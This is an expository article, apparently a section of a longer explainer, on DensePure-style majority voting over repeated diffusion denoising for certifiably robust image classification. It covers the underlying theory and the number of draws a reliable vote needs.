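# Majority voting over repeated diffusion denoising: how many draws a robust classifier needs, and what they cost

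## How a classifier votes over denoised copies of one image

Majority voting over repeated diffusion denoising is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. It places a diffusion model, a generative neural network that can remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoising is random, so one noisy image can produce many slightly different clean ones. The classifier labels each of them, and the method returns the most frequent label. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete defence of the same name built on this idea. The rule is usually called a "majority vote", but it is strictly a plurality vote because a label can win with fewer than half of the votes.

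DensePure combines two older techniques that address neural networks' sensitivity to small changes in their input. Randomized smoothing adds noise to an input to prove that small changes to it cannot alter the label. Diffusion purification uses a generative model to remove noise.

### Adversarial perturbations

A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel an image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for such images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. To make one, they took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that makes the classifier give x + r that label. They measured the size of r by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Finding the exact smallest change is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. They tested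 this on AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, using randomly chosen photographs. The altered photographs looked unchanged, but AlexNet labelled every one an ostrich.

Random noise causes far fewer classification errors than a chosen perturbation of similar size. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on small networks that read handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For one network, tailored perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused an error on every image, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused none. Few directions of change cause errors, so random sampling around an image seldom finds them.

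Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports in its guide to attacks on machine learning that one research team circumvented 13 published defences and another bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Many defences had passed tests only against weak attacks, so researchers now expect tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Some researchers look for proofs instead, since a proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. NIST lists three classes of defence that have held up: randomized smoothing, adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels) and formal verification.

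### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an arbitrary classifier f, the base classifier, and build a new one, g, out of it. To label an image x, g considers all the noisy images x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and returns the class that f assigns to them most often:

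g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

An attacker who moves x by a small amount also moves the whole cloud of noisy images by that amount. The old and new clouds overlap almost entirely, so the label frequencies can shift only a little, and a class with a comfortable lead keeps it. A theorem by Cohen and colleagues turns the lead into a certified radius, a Euclidean distance below which no perturbation can change the label that g returns. The radius grows with σ and with p_A, the probability that f returns the leading class on a noisy image. The theorem assumes nothing else about f, and even allows it to be random, which DensePure relies on.

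Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so one runs f on a large number N of noisy copies of the input and uses the results to derive a lower bound on p_A that holds with high confidence.

A good f is hard to find because it must recognise images under heavy noise, which ordinary classifiers do badly. One remedy is to train a classifier on noisy images. Another is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treat the pair as f, an approach that *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) credits to Salman and colleagues. If the denoiser works well, the classifier receives images close to the clean ones it was trained on. Diffusion models are very good denoisers because they are trained to remove noise.

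### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

A diffusion model has a forward process, which gradually turns an image into noise, and a reverse process, which turns noise back into an image. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made standard, the forward process has 1,000 timesteps and nothing in it is learned. Each step t shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance βₜ, which rises in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Because Gaussian noises add up to Gaussian noise, one can jump to any timestep directly:

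xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the clean image and ᾱₜ is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. This product measures how much of the image remains, and it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases.

For the way back, Ho and colleagues train a network that receives a noisy image and its timestep and estimates the noise in it. Writing ε̂ for that estimate, one reverse step is

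xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √(1 − βₜ) + sₜ · z

The bracket removes a little of the estimated noise, and the last term adds some noise back. In that term, sₜ sets the size of the noise, and z is a fresh Gaussian sample at every step except the last, where it is zero. Because of this added noise, two runs from the same starting point end in different images.

A diffusion model generates a picture by running the reverse process from pure noise, and it can clean an existing picture by starting that process partway. DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), cleans images this way and is the direct forerunner of DensePure. It takes a possibly attacked image, runs the forward process up to a moderate timestep, runs the reverse process back once, and classifies the result.

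The forward process must add enough noise to remove the adversarial perturbation, but too much noise also erases the object. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images get steadily closer as the noise grows. They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean original, and two of the three terms in that bound increase with the timestep.

DiffPure labels an image from a single random purification run, and another run on the same image might give a different label. The obvious response is to repeat the purification and take a vote over the resulting labels. *An Overview of Diffusion Models*, a 2024 survey, describes this procedure and adds that it still lacks an end-to-end analysis.

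### The DensePure algorithm

DensePure uses a pretrained diffusion model, a pretrained classifier and a noise level σ, and trains neither network further. It classifies an image x as follows.

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x, once. The result is a noisy copy.
2. Find the timestep n at which ᾱₙ comes closest to 1/(1 + σ²).
3. Multiply the noisy copy by √ᾱₙ.
4. Run the reverse process from timestep n down to a clean image, K times, with a different random seed each time. Each run is one draw.
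5. Classify the K resulting images and return the most frequent label.

Steps 2 and 3 convert between two noise conventions, a conversion Carlini and colleagues had already worked out for their own method. Randomized smoothing leaves the image at full strength and adds noise of variance σ². A diffusion model's input is an image scaled by √ᾱₜ, with noise of variance 1 − ᾱₜ. Multiplying the noisy copy by √ᾱₜ gives the image the right scale and leaves noise of variance ᾱₜσ². The noise variances match when ᾱₜσ² = 1 − ᾱₜ, so ᾱₜ = 1/(1 + σ²).

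If σ = 0.5, then σ² = 0.25 and ᾱ = 1/1.25 = 0.8. Scaling the noisy image by √0.8 ≈ 0.894 reduces the noise from 0.5 to about 0.447. This matches √(1 − 0.8), the noise level in the diffusion model's training images at the timestep where ᾱ = 0.8. On the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, ᾱ passes 0.8 at about step 145 of 1,000, so the reverse process only has to cover the last seventh of its usual steps.

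The diffusion model works with pixel values from −1 to 1, while published robustness results assume values from 0 to 1. The first range is twice as wide, so σ = 0.5 in the calculation above appears as σ = 0.25 in the tables of results. Carlini and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both test the three noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which correspond to ᾱ = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. On the linear schedule, denoising starts from about steps 145, 259 and 397 for these levels.

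Denoising can fail badly when the noise in an image doesn't match the level the denoiser is set for. Carlini and colleagues trained a denoiser for a single noise level, σ = 0.25, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A classifier labelled 79% of its outputs correctly at that level but only 16% at σ = 0.5. A full diffusion model is trained on all noise levels, but it still relies on the timestep to indicate how much noise its input contains.

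Running all 145 steps for every draw would be slow, so Xiao and colleagues use a known shortcut. They pick b timesteps spread evenly between n and 1, jump from each to the next, and recompute the noise variances for the longer jumps. Their standard setting is K = 40 draws of b = 10 steps. When denoising starts at step 145, each jump covers about 15 of the original steps.

### Two sources of randomness

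DensePure uses randomness in two steps. The Gaussian noise in step 1 determines which noisy copy the diffusion model receives, and each seed in step 4 determines which clean image the model makes from that copy. Steps 1 to 5 form the base classifier f of randomized smoothing, so certifying one input requires repeating all of them N times, with new Gaussian noise each time.

| Number | What it counts | What changes from one to the next | DensePure | One-shot denoising |
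|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | noisy copies of one input | the Gaussian noise | 100,000 on CIFAR-10, 10,000 on ImageNet | the same |
| K | draws from one noisy copy | the seed of the reverse process | 40 | 1 |
| b | denoising steps in one draw | the timestep | 10 | 1 |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certifying one input takes N × K × b denoiser calls, where a call is one pass through the diffusion network.

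The counts over N and K are easy to confuse because both count labels and papers call either one a majority vote. Suppose that 40 draws from one noisy copy of a panda photograph split into 22 for "panda", 13 for "bear" and 5 for "dog". The inner vote labels this copy "panda". The outer count then adds one entry for "panda" and does not include the 18 draws for other labels. The entry would be the same if the split were 16, 14 and 10.

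Suppose the Gaussian noise in another copy obscures the panda's markings, so that a draw from it comes out as a panda three times in ten and as a bear the other seven. All 40 draws start from this same copy. Extra draws make the vote for "bear" more certain, because they average over the seeds but don't change the Gaussian noise.

The inner vote thus depends on q, the probability that a single draw from a given noisy copy gets the right label. For the damaged copy, q is 0.3; for others, it may be 0.55 or 0.95. The certificate depends on p_A, which averages over all noisy copies and all draws. Voting can raise p_A only through copies whose draws already favour the right label.

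Repeating DiffPure from the start would add new forward noise and new reverse noise each time, so a vote over the runs would average over both. DensePure instead makes all K draws from the same noisy copy.

### Why one-shot denoising leaves nothing to vote over

Carlini and colleagues use the diffusion model more simply. They estimate the clean image directly, by subtracting the network's noise estimate from the noisy image and undoing the scaling.

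x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

They stop there and classify x̂₀, which is one-shot denoising with b = 1. The formula contains no random term, so the same noisy copy gives the same image every time. With a deterministic classifier, forty draws from that copy would produce forty identical votes. The only randomness comes from the Gaussian noise at the outer level.

The variance of a reverse jump shows how the draws come apart once b exceeds 1. In the smaller of the two variants that Ho and colleagues consider, a jump from timestep t to an earlier timestep m adds fresh noise of variance

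(1 − ᾱₘ)/(1 − ᾱₜ) · (1 − ᾱₜ/ᾱₘ)

A jump straight to the clean image has ᾱₘ = 1, so the variance is zero, but stopping at an intermediate step adds fresh noise. For a run that starts at step 145 and pauses at step 72, where ᾱ is about 0.94, the formula gives a variance of 0.043, or a standard deviation of about 0.21. The total noise variance at step 72 should be 0.056, so about three quarters of the noise is new and differs from draw to draw. The network therefore receives a somewhat different noisy image each time, and may produce different details where the original noise has left the content ambiguous. A draw of b steps receives fresh noise b − 1 times, since the final step adds none.

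Carlini and colleagues saw this fresh noise as a reason to avoid multi-step denoising. At the first step, the network has all the information about the original that the noisy copy contains, and each later injection of noise can only destroy some of it. In their examples, one-shot images are blurry but mostly faithful. Multi-step images are sharper, but some of their detail was not in the original and can belong to an object of another class. One-shot denoising also needs far less compute, at one denoiser call per noisy copy. DensePure uses multi-step denoising to produce draws that differ, though each draw is less reliable. This helps only if the vote corrects more errors than the extra randomness introduces.

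An inner vote needs a sampler that injects fresh noise between its steps, because taking several steps does not by itself make the draws differ. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise between its 18 steps and makes 35 denoiser calls per image. From one noisy copy, it returns the same image on every run, as one-shot denoising does.

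## What distribution the draws come from

If the reverse process is exact, each draw from one noisy copy is a random sample from the clean images that could have produced that copy, with likelier images drawn more often. This is called the posterior distribution. Xiao and colleagues derive its density in their Theorem 3.1, and that density determines q, the chance that a single draw is right.

### The density of a draw

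Let y be the noisy copy before DensePure rescales it, and let p(x) be the data density, which measures how common images like x are among clean images. According to the theorem,

density of a draw at x ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". The first factor favours common images. The second is a Gaussian centred on the noisy copy, so it favours images close to y, and σ sets how quickly that preference fades with distance.

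The proof has two steps. The first uses Brian Anderson's 1982 result that an exact reverse process produces the same pairs of clean and noisy images, with the same frequencies, as the forward process. The chance that a reverse run from a given noisy image ends at x therefore equals the chance that this noisy image came from x.

The second step is Bayes' rule, which multiplies p(x) by the probability of getting the noisy image from x. The diffusion model receives √ᾱ · y. Starting from x, the forward process produces noisy images with mean √ᾱ · x and variance 1 − ᾱ, so the density at √ᾱ · y is proportional to

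exp(−‖√ᾱ · y − √ᾱ · x‖² / 2(1 − ᾱ)) = exp(−‖y − x‖² / 2σ²)

The two sides are equal because (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ = σ², which is the noise-matching rule ᾱ = 1/(1 + σ²) in another form. Multiplying by p(x) gives the theorem. (The published proof has the rescaled input in the last exponent where the original one belongs, but the theorem itself is correct.)

The density of an ideal draw is zero wherever p(x) is zero, so ideal draws always resemble the classifier's training images. One-shot denoising does not guarantee this. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) explains that training pushes a denoiser towards the posterior mean, which is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If those images include a panda and a bear, their average may not look like either animal.

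q is the integral of the density over all images that the classifier assigns to the true class. With a perfect classifier, q is the posterior probability of the true class given the noisy copy. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, estimate this probability without any draws. They use a diffusion model that accepts a class label as an extra input, compute a lower bound on the likelihood of the noisy image for each class, and combine the bounds by Bayes' rule. The inner vote estimates the same class probabilities by sampling.

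### Two classes on a line

Suppose images are single numbers and only two clean images exist, −1 with weight 0.7 and +1 with weight 0.3, each the only member of its class. The theorem assumes a smooth density, so strictly these are two very narrow peaks. The noisy copy is y = 0.2, slightly closer to +1.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight × Gaussian factor for −1 | 0.7 × 0.487 = 0.341 | 0.7 × 0.056 = 0.039 |
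| Weight × Gaussian factor for +1 | 0.3 × 0.726 = 0.218 | 0.3 × 0.278 = 0.083 |
| Share of draws at −1 | 61% | 32% |
| Share of draws at +1 | 39% | 68% |

If −1 is the true class, q is 0.61 at σ = 1, so a large enough vote returns the right label. At σ = 0.5, q is 0.32, so a large vote returns the wrong label. Most draws go to the nearest image when there is little noise, but as noise increases, distance matters less and the class weights matter more. The two classes get equal shares of the draws when y = 0.42σ², or at σ ≈ 0.69 for y = 0.2.

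More noise helps for this copy, but not in general. At σ = 0.5, an original at −1 rarely produces y = 0.2, because the noise has to raise it by 2.4 standard deviations. When σ increases from 0.5 to 1, the ideal vote's error rate rises from about 1% to 8% over all noisy copies of −1, and from about 4% to 28% over copies of +1. Larger noise is still useful in randomized smoothing, despite these extra errors, because it can certify a larger radius.

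The ideal vote is also at least as accurate, on average, as a single ideal draw. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* that, given the noisy copy, the original's label and the draw's label are independent samples from the same class probabilities. The two labels therefore agree with a probability equal to the sum of the squared class probabilities. A vote over unlimited draws always picks the most likely class, so it is right with that class's probability, which is never less than the sum of squares. For y = 0.2 and σ = 1, a single draw is right with probability 0.61² + 0.39² ≈ 0.52, and the vote is right with probability 0.61.

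### How noise changes the class of real images

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, ran an experiment much like the inner vote with K = 2. They stopped the reverse process partway, continued it twice from the same noisy state with independent noise, and checked whether both results belonged to the same class. They used several image collections, each reduced to two classes, such as pandas and seashores. The probability of agreement was close to 1 when the runs split at low noise and fell to 0.5, chance level, when they split at high noise.

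Biroli and colleagues can predict from the data the noise level at which the fall occurs. It is roughly where the added noise becomes as large as the variation between the classes along the data's main direction. In their model with two Gaussian classes, two runs agree about 77.5% of the time at this noise level. If all noisy states were alike, about 87% of the draws from each state would land in one class and 13% in the other.

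With many classes the change can be abrupt. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), ImageNet photographs kept their class until the noise reached about 60% of the forward process, and then the similarity between original and denoised image dropped sharply. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, found similar jumps in classification error for two large image generators, about halfway through the process for DiT-XL and close to pure noise for Stable Diffusion 3. They attribute the difference to Stable Diffusion 3 being the stronger model, but the positions are hard to compare directly because the models add noise on different schedules.

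These results suggest that an inner vote matters most in a limited range of noise levels around the jump. In that range, the true class leads by a modest margin in many copies, but a single draw often gives a different class. Well below the jump, nearly all draws from a copy already agree, and well above it, the true class has little or no lead for a vote to detect.

### The robust region of the densest point

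Xiao and colleagues also ask which inputs the diffusion model would restore to the right class. For convenience, their Theorem 3.3 replaces the random draws with a deterministic rule that always returns the image x at which the posterior density above is highest, so the theorem does not analyse the vote.

Take an image x₀ with the right label and an image x₀′ with a wrong one. Comparing the logarithms of their posterior densities shows that x₀ wins if

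(y − x₀) · (x₀′ − x₀) < σ² ln(p(x₀)/p(x₀′)) + ½‖x₀′ − x₀‖²

The terms in ‖y‖² cancel, so the boundary is a plane perpendicular to the line between the two images. If the images are equally common, the plane lies halfway between them. If x₀ is more common, the plane moves towards x₀′, and it moves further when σ is larger. In the example on the line, the boundary is at 0.42σ², which is also where the result of the vote changes.

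For x₀ to be denser than every wrongly labelled image, y must lie on the correct side of all these planes. The inputs y that do so form a convex set around x₀, meaning a set without dents or holes. But the densest point can be any image with the right label, not just x₀. The full robust region is therefore the union of the convex sets around all correctly labelled images, and this union need not be convex.

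Suppose that three equally common images lie on a line, with pandas at 0 and 1 and a bear at 3. The convex set around the first panda extends to 1.5, halfway to the bear, and the set around the second extends to 2. An input that starts at 0 can therefore move up to 2 and still be classified as a panda, although past 0.5 the rule returns the second panda instead of the first. Similarly, when a class has many varied images, some of them can increase how far an input can move from the others without changing class.

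The theorem offers an explanation but is not usable as a certificate, because nobody knows p(x) for real images. Xiao and colleagues also note that finding the exact radius of such a union is typically NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. The theorem's radius also differs from the certified radius of randomized smoothing, which concerns the image before Gaussian noise is added. The theorem's y is the input to the reverse process, and in DensePure that input already contains the noise.

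### The densest point and the most probable label

DensePure takes a majority vote rather than searching for the densest point. The vote estimates which label has the most total probability. Xiao and colleagues present it as an approximation to the label of the high-density region, but the two rules can give different labels.

Suppose seven clean images are all at the same distance from the noisy copy, so the Gaussian factor is the same for each. One is a panda with weight 0.4, and the other six are bears with weight 0.1 each. The panda is the most probable image, so the rule in Theorem 3.3 returns "panda". But 60% of the draws are bears, so a vote over many draws returns "bear". If the weights are right, "bear" is also the better answer, since it is correct 60% of the time.

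The mismatch between a cluster's peak density and its probability can be far larger in images with thousands of pixel values. Suppose that the posterior consists of two round Gaussian clusters, one per class, with equal probability, and that one is 1% wider than the other. The narrower cluster's peak is then higher by a factor of 1.01 for each dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that makes the peak about 19 trillion times higher. The narrower cluster would still contain the densest point if only one draw in a trillion came from it. *Local MAP Sampling for Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same distinction for a mixture of Gaussians, where choosing the highest peak depends on height, whereas posterior sampling visits each cluster in proportion to its probability.

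In real diffusion models, the images with the highest density are unusual. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that steers towards high density and compared its CIFAR-10 results with 512 ordinary draws from the same noisy image. At every noise level they tested, the sampler's image had a higher density than all the draws, but it was blurry. In models for larger pictures, the high-density images looked like cartoons, although the training data contained none, or like blank images when the noise was heavy. Simple pictures have high density, but they are so few compared with detailed ones that ordinary draws practically never produce them.

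The sampler of Karczewski and colleagues finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data, so for other data there could be denser images than the ones it finds. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may do badly on both the sampler's images and the densest ones. Hoang and colleagues' practical method, which is closer to the idea behind Theorem 3.3, moves an input towards a nearby density peak. It searches only within a small radius of the input, which limits how far the result can drift from the original picture.

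The argument for voting therefore depends on Theorem 3.1, not Theorem 3.3. If the draws follow the true posterior and the classifier labels them correctly, the most frequent label is the best possible guess for that noisy copy. The label of the densest point has no such guarantee, and the robust region in Theorem 3.3 does not automatically apply to the vote.

### Errors that more draws leave in place

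A vote over K draws has two kinds of error, sampling noise and bias. Sampling noise comes from using a limited number of draws, and it shrinks as K grows. Bias arises because a real sampler's draws don't quite follow the true posterior, and increasing K doesn't reduce it. Suppose there are two classes and the true one has a posterior probability of 0.55, but the sampler produces it only 48% of the time. A vote over a few draws is then right about half the time, and a vote over very many draws is almost always wrong.

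One source of bias is the network. Its noise estimate is a rescaled estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, which the exact reverse process needs. Theorem 3.4 links errors in the score to errors in the draws. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

KL(ideal draws, learned draws) = ½ ∫₀ᵗ g(τ)² · E‖true score − learned score‖² dτ

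Here g(τ) is the strength of the noise at time τ, and E is an average over noisy images. If the learned score is exact, the divergence is zero. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D can change any class's share of the draws by at most √(D/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 0.1, enough to reduce a 55% share to 45%.

The proof supports a weaker claim than the theorem states. It compares entire reverse runs, which gives an upper bound on the divergence between the final images rather than an exact value. It also averages the score error over all noisy images, although the draws start from one particular noisy copy. The proof therefore bounds only the average divergence over typical noisy copies. An attacker looks for unusual inputs, where the score error may be larger.

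Xiao and colleagues add that the ideal and learned draws coincide if the training loss is zero. This holds for the score error, but not for the loss that developers minimise. Hoang and colleagues show that this loss equals the score error plus a constant, because no network can predict random noise perfectly. A perfect fit to the training images would not give the right posterior either. Biroli and colleagues show that the reverse process would then reproduce training images. The inner vote would be a vote among those images, weighted by their distance from the noisy copy. With an exact fit, the number of training images needed to avoid this grows exponentially with the number of pixels. In practice, networks avoid the problem by learning a smoother score than the exact fit.

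Replacing the network with a perfect denoiser, which is possible for simple synthetic data, shows how much of the error comes from the network. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) reports this test for three samplers on several kinds of synthetic signal. In 14 of 18 denoising cases, the swap changed the average error by 0.05 decibels or less, and the largest improvement was 0.77 decibels. Learned denoisers can therefore come close to ideal ones on simple signals. But the test measured errors in the posterior mean of synthetic signals, so it doesn't show how much the class shares would change for photographs.

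Taking few steps adds a second bias, even with a perfect denoiser. Each reverse step draws from a Gaussian centered on a single predicted value. A Gaussian is accurate for short steps, but after a long step the true distribution may have two peaks, one for each class. In the example on the line with y = 0.2, suppose the sampler takes two steps, the first ending when the noise variance has fallen to a fifth of its starting value. With the smaller of the two noise variances that Ho and colleagues consider for the reverse step, −1 gets 71% of the draws at σ = 1 instead of the correct 61%. At σ = 0.5, it gets 6% instead of 32%.

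In both cases, the few-step sampler exaggerates the lead of the winning class without changing the winner. With more classes, it can also change the winner. If images at −1, 0 and +1 have posterior probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45%, one-shot denoising returns their average, which is the image at 0, the least likely of the three.

This bias may be modest in practice. In *Purify++*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) varied the number of steps in a single purification run on CIFAR-10. With a basic sampler, going from 25 to 100 steps raised accuracy on attacked images only from 88.0% to 89.3%, although it greatly improved the quality of images generated from scratch. They suggest that purification suffers less from long steps because it starts from a lightly noised picture instead of pure noise. DensePure's standard setting is 10 steps, fewer than they tested.

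*Purify++* also lets the user adjust the noise in the reverse process, from none to the full amount. Zhang, Luo and Zhang prove that, with an exact score, every setting gives the same overall distribution of images. This holds over all noisy inputs together, but the draws from one noisy copy follow the posterior only with the full amount of noise. In the example on the line at σ = 1, the noise-free version sends every input above about 0.28 to +1 and every input below it to −1, which gives the correct overall proportions of 30% and 70%. But for inputs between 0.28 and 0.42 it returns +1 even though −1 is more probable, while a large vote over draws made with the full amount of noise returns −1.

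## How reliability grows with the number of draws

The sampling noise in a vote shrinks as K grows, and a simple probability model shows how fast. For a given noisy copy, each draw's label depends only on that draw's random noise, so independent seeds give independent labels. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) uses the same argument for votes among random variants of a language model. The K labels behave like K tosses of one biased coin that gives the right label with probability q. Because q describes the real sampler, it already includes any bias in the draws.

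### The exact probability for two classes

Suppose that every draw gives one of two labels and that K is odd. The vote is right when at least (K + 1)/2 of the draws are right. The number of right draws follows a binomial distribution, so

P(vote is right) = Σ C(K, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (K + 1)/2 to K

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of K. For three draws with q = 0.6, this gives 0.6³ + 3 · 0.6² · 0.4 = 0.648.

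| q | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 11 | K = 41 | K = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.593 | 0.633 | 0.741 | 0.844 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.903 | 0.979 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.942 | 0.988 | 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

At q = 0.8, eleven draws are nearly enough for 99% reliability. At q = 0.55, a vote over 101 draws is still wrong about 16% of the time.

Each further pair of draws adds less than the one before. Two new draws can change the result only if the earlier ones were split as evenly as an odd number allows, and such splits become rarer as K grows. Yi Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the exact gain from K to K + 2 draws:

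C(K, (K+1)/2) · (q(1 − q))^((K+1)/2) · (2q − 1)

At q = 0.6, going from one draw to three raises reliability by 4.8 percentage points. Going from 39 to 41 raises it by 0.55 points, and going from 99 to 101 raises it by 0.10.

### The number of draws a margin requires

The binomial sum does not show directly how many draws a given q needs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula, which holds for every K when q is above ½:

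P(vote is wrong) ≤ exp(−2K(q − ½)²)

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the short proof. The vote fails only if the share of right draws, which is q on average, comes out at ½ or less, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent trials falls that far below its mean. The bound is loose. At q = 0.6 and K = 41, it allows an error rate of 44%, while the true rate is about 10%.

A normal approximation comes closer. The share of right draws has mean q and standard deviation √(q(1 − q)/K). For the vote to be right with a chosen reliability, q must exceed ½ by z of these standard deviations, where z is 2.33 for 99%. Solving for K gives

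K ≈ z² · q(1 − q) / (q − ½)²

| q | Margin q − ½ | Draws for 99%, normal approximation | Draws for 99%, Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 10 | 26 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 130 | 231 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 540 | 922 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 13,500 | 23,000 |

The approximation is slightly optimistic. By the exact formula, 99% reliability takes 13 draws at q = 0.8 and 133 at q = 0.6.

The number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of the margin because the right label's average lead grows in proportion to K, while the scatter in that lead grows only with √K. At q = 0.51, the right label leads by two votes on average after 100 draws, but the scatter is about ten votes. After 10,000 draws, the average lead is 200 votes and the scatter is about 100. A margin ten times smaller therefore requires a hundred times as many draws. The same square root appears in randomized smoothing, where the width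 of a confidence interval shrinks as √(log(1/α)/n) for n samples and failure probability α (Voráček, 2024, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*).

Increasing the reliability takes fewer extra draws than compensating for a smaller margin, because the number of draws grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. At q = 0.6, raising the reliability from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of draws needed from about 130 to about 230. Halving the margin requires four times as many draws.

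No single K suits every input, because q varies between noisy copies and is unknown beforehand. With two classes, DensePure's 40 draws give 99% reliability only when q is above about 0.68. At q = 0.55, their majority vote gives the right label only 74% of the time. At q = 0.8, about a third of the draws would be enough for 99% reliability, which is why some methods stop early.

The votes on the remaining copies settle slowly as K grows. Liu considers a population in which q varies smoothly, with no unusual concentration around ½. The difference in accuracy between voting over K draws and over unlimited draws is then at most about B√(π/2K), where B is the highest density of q. Going from 40 draws to 160 only halves this bound.

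### More than two classes

With many classes, a label can win with less than half of the draws, so the margin that matters is the one over the runner-up. Let p₁ be the probability that a draw gives the leading label and p₂ the probability that it gives the runner-up. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove that

P(runner-up matches or beats the leader) ≤ (1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)ᴷ

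They study repeated answers from language models, but the proof needs only independent draws. Score each draw +1 if it gives the leading label, −1 if it gives the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and let D be the total. The leader fails to win when D ≤ 0. For any positive number t, the quantity e^(−tD) is at least 1 in every such case, so the probability of failure cannot exceed the average of e^(−tD). Because the draws are independent, this average is the K-th power of the average for one draw, which is

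p₁e^(−t) + p₂e^t + (1 − p₁ − p₂)

Choosing t so that e^(2t) = p₁/p₂ gives the smallest value, 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2√(p₁p₂), which equals 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)².

For p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.3, the expression in the bracket is 0.9928, so the bound on the probability of error is 0.75 at K = 40 and falls below 1% only at 640 draws. This bound is also conservative. Each draw adds 0.1 to the lead on average, with a variance of 0.69, and a normal approximation gives about 370 draws for 99% reliability. At K = 40, the leader beats this runner-up about 78% of the time if ties are broken by a coin toss.

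To cover all rivals, Nguyen and colleagues add up the bounds for each. Rivals with small shares add little to the total. If the other 30% of the draws in this example are spread evenly over the remaining 998 ImageNet classes, the chance that any of those classes matches the leader after 40 draws is below one in 100,000. *Odds Law* also has a cruder version that treats every rival as if it were as strong as the runner-up. With 1,000 classes, that version requires about 2,300 draws instead of 640.

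The result now depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on q. Liu compares two cases with three classes. In the first, all wrong draws go to a single class, and in the second, they are split equally between the two wrong classes. At q = 0.4, a vote over three draws is right 35.2% of the time in the first case and 42.4% in the second. With unlimited draws, the vote is always wrong in the first case and always right in the second.

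Errors in image classification often concentrate on one class. Cohen and colleagues observed that, under Gaussian noise, the probability their classifiers did not give to the leading class typically went to one runner-up rather than to many classes. They counted labels over different noisy copies, but if several draws from one copy behave similarly, the true label usually needs close to half of the draws to win, and the two-class table is a reasonable guide.

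### Ties

DensePure's standard K is even, so two labels can tie. With two classes, q = 0.6 and K = 40, the correct label wins 87.0% of the time, loses 7.4% and ties 5.5%. Ties are most common when the two classes are equally likely. With q = 0.5 and the same K, 12.5% of votes tie.

If a coin toss breaks ties, a vote over 40 draws is no more reliable than a vote over 39. Liu proves this by discarding one of the 40 votes at random. A label that was ahead stays ahead, because its lead was at least two, and a tie goes to either label with equal probability. Discarding a vote therefore has the same effect as breaking ties with a coin toss, and it leaves an ordinary vote over 39 draws. Both votes are right 89.8% of the time.

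A fixed rule for ties favours some classes over others. If a program returns whichever tied label comes first in its list of classes, the vote in this example is right 92.6% of the time when the true class comes first and 87.0% when it comes second. An odd K prevents ties between two classes, but with three or more classes ties can still happen, as when five draws split 2, 2 and 1.

### When a wrong class leads

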